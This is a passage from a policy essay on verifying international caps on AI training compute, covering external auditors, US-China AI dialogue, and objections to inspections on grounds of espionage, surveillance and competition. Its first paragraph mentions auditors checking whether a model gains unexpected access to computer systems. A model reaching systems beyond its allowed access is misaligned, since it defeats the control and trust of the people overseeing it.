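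According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. These auditors will monitor the safety of models, for instance whether a model gains access to computer systems in unexpected ways. They won't verify how much compute a company used, and the companies that hire them can presumably limit what they see. Still, a later compute audit could build on an outsider's regular access to a frontier developer.

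The White House has also set up an AI task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Crowell & Moring expect it to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, or by early February 2027.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China are discussing AI, but not limits on training. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's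 Treasury Secretary*).

Even the warning channel needs some of the same groundwork as verification. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to pass on and employ technical staff to do it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

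The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, supported his view. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said in an interview that the two presidents did agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also said that American companies had to keep their technological lead, which is hard to reconcile with a cap that would stop them from training larger models.

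Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An agreement like Daley's example, which requires warning but sets no limit, would be a smaller step from the present talks than a cap would be. It would also need much of the same equipment as a cap.

### Objections and replies

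Some governments will see inspections as an attack on their sovereignty. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side soon turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Beijing naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

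Random sampling would fall mostly on American companies, despite the usual reply that inspections would be reciprocal, as they were under the nuclear treaties. In a sample of 1,000 H100-equivalents from the world's known stock, more than 700 would belong to five American companies and about 55 to Chinese ones. That might reassure Beijing, but it gives Washington a reason to object, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. Other countries object that two foreign powers would write the rules for them. Scher and colleagues propose offering these countries security, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and possible seats on the council later, and imposing sanctions on those that still refuse.

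The hardest objection to answer is probably that inspections would enable industrial and military espionage. Daley explains that an inspector who checks chip inventories, network traffic and utilisation also learns how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites do secret work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. He compares AI with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors can't examine a fermentation plant without learning its owner's commercial secrets, whereas counting missile silos reveals little else. Partly for this reason, the treaty that bans biological weapons still has no permanent inspectorate.

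Hashes, trusted clusters and pass-or-fail answers should greatly reduce what an inspector learns. Daley adds that the inspected state must be able to verify what the other side collected and kept, rather than trust a promise to ignore the rest. He cites research that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole regime against a hostile state. Harmless-looking records can also become revealing when an intelligence agency combines them with satellite images and job advertisements, or analyses them years later with better AI.

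Daley fears a vicious circle. A state that is worried about spying shares less, so the other side is less sure it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first state more worried about spying. He doesn't think the circle can be broken completely, but he expects the early trials he recommends to make it harder for opponents to inflate their demands.

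People who oppose surveillance can object to the same instruments, because a government that can see what every large computer is doing might use that power against its critics or competitors. To reduce the risk of abuse, Baker and colleagues propose keeping verification to large-scale computing, restricting what each device can record, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but consider the present course worse.

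Limiting verification to large-scale computing is a good safeguard under a high cap but a weaker one under a low cap, because the regime then has to register clusters that cost half a million dollars, which universities and medium-sized companies also own. Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. The interviews would cover people's ideas and conversations, which a count of chips does not. Baker and colleagues warn separately that any improved lie-detection technology used in interviews could be abused.

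The last objection is that rules protect the leading companies. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting corporations use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". Large companies can spread the cost of transcripts, secure storage and compliance staff over much more revenue than a newcomer can.

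A high threshold solves most of this, because a company that can pay for 100,000 H100s can also afford an audit, and smaller companies have nothing to report. The verifier could also pay for the inspections. But neither measure reduces the advantage that a ban gives to existing models. If companies may keep selling models trained above the limit before it took effect, a newcomer can't legally train an equal one with the same methods. A treaty could require the owners to license those models on fair terms, or restrict their use too, which would create another rule to verify.
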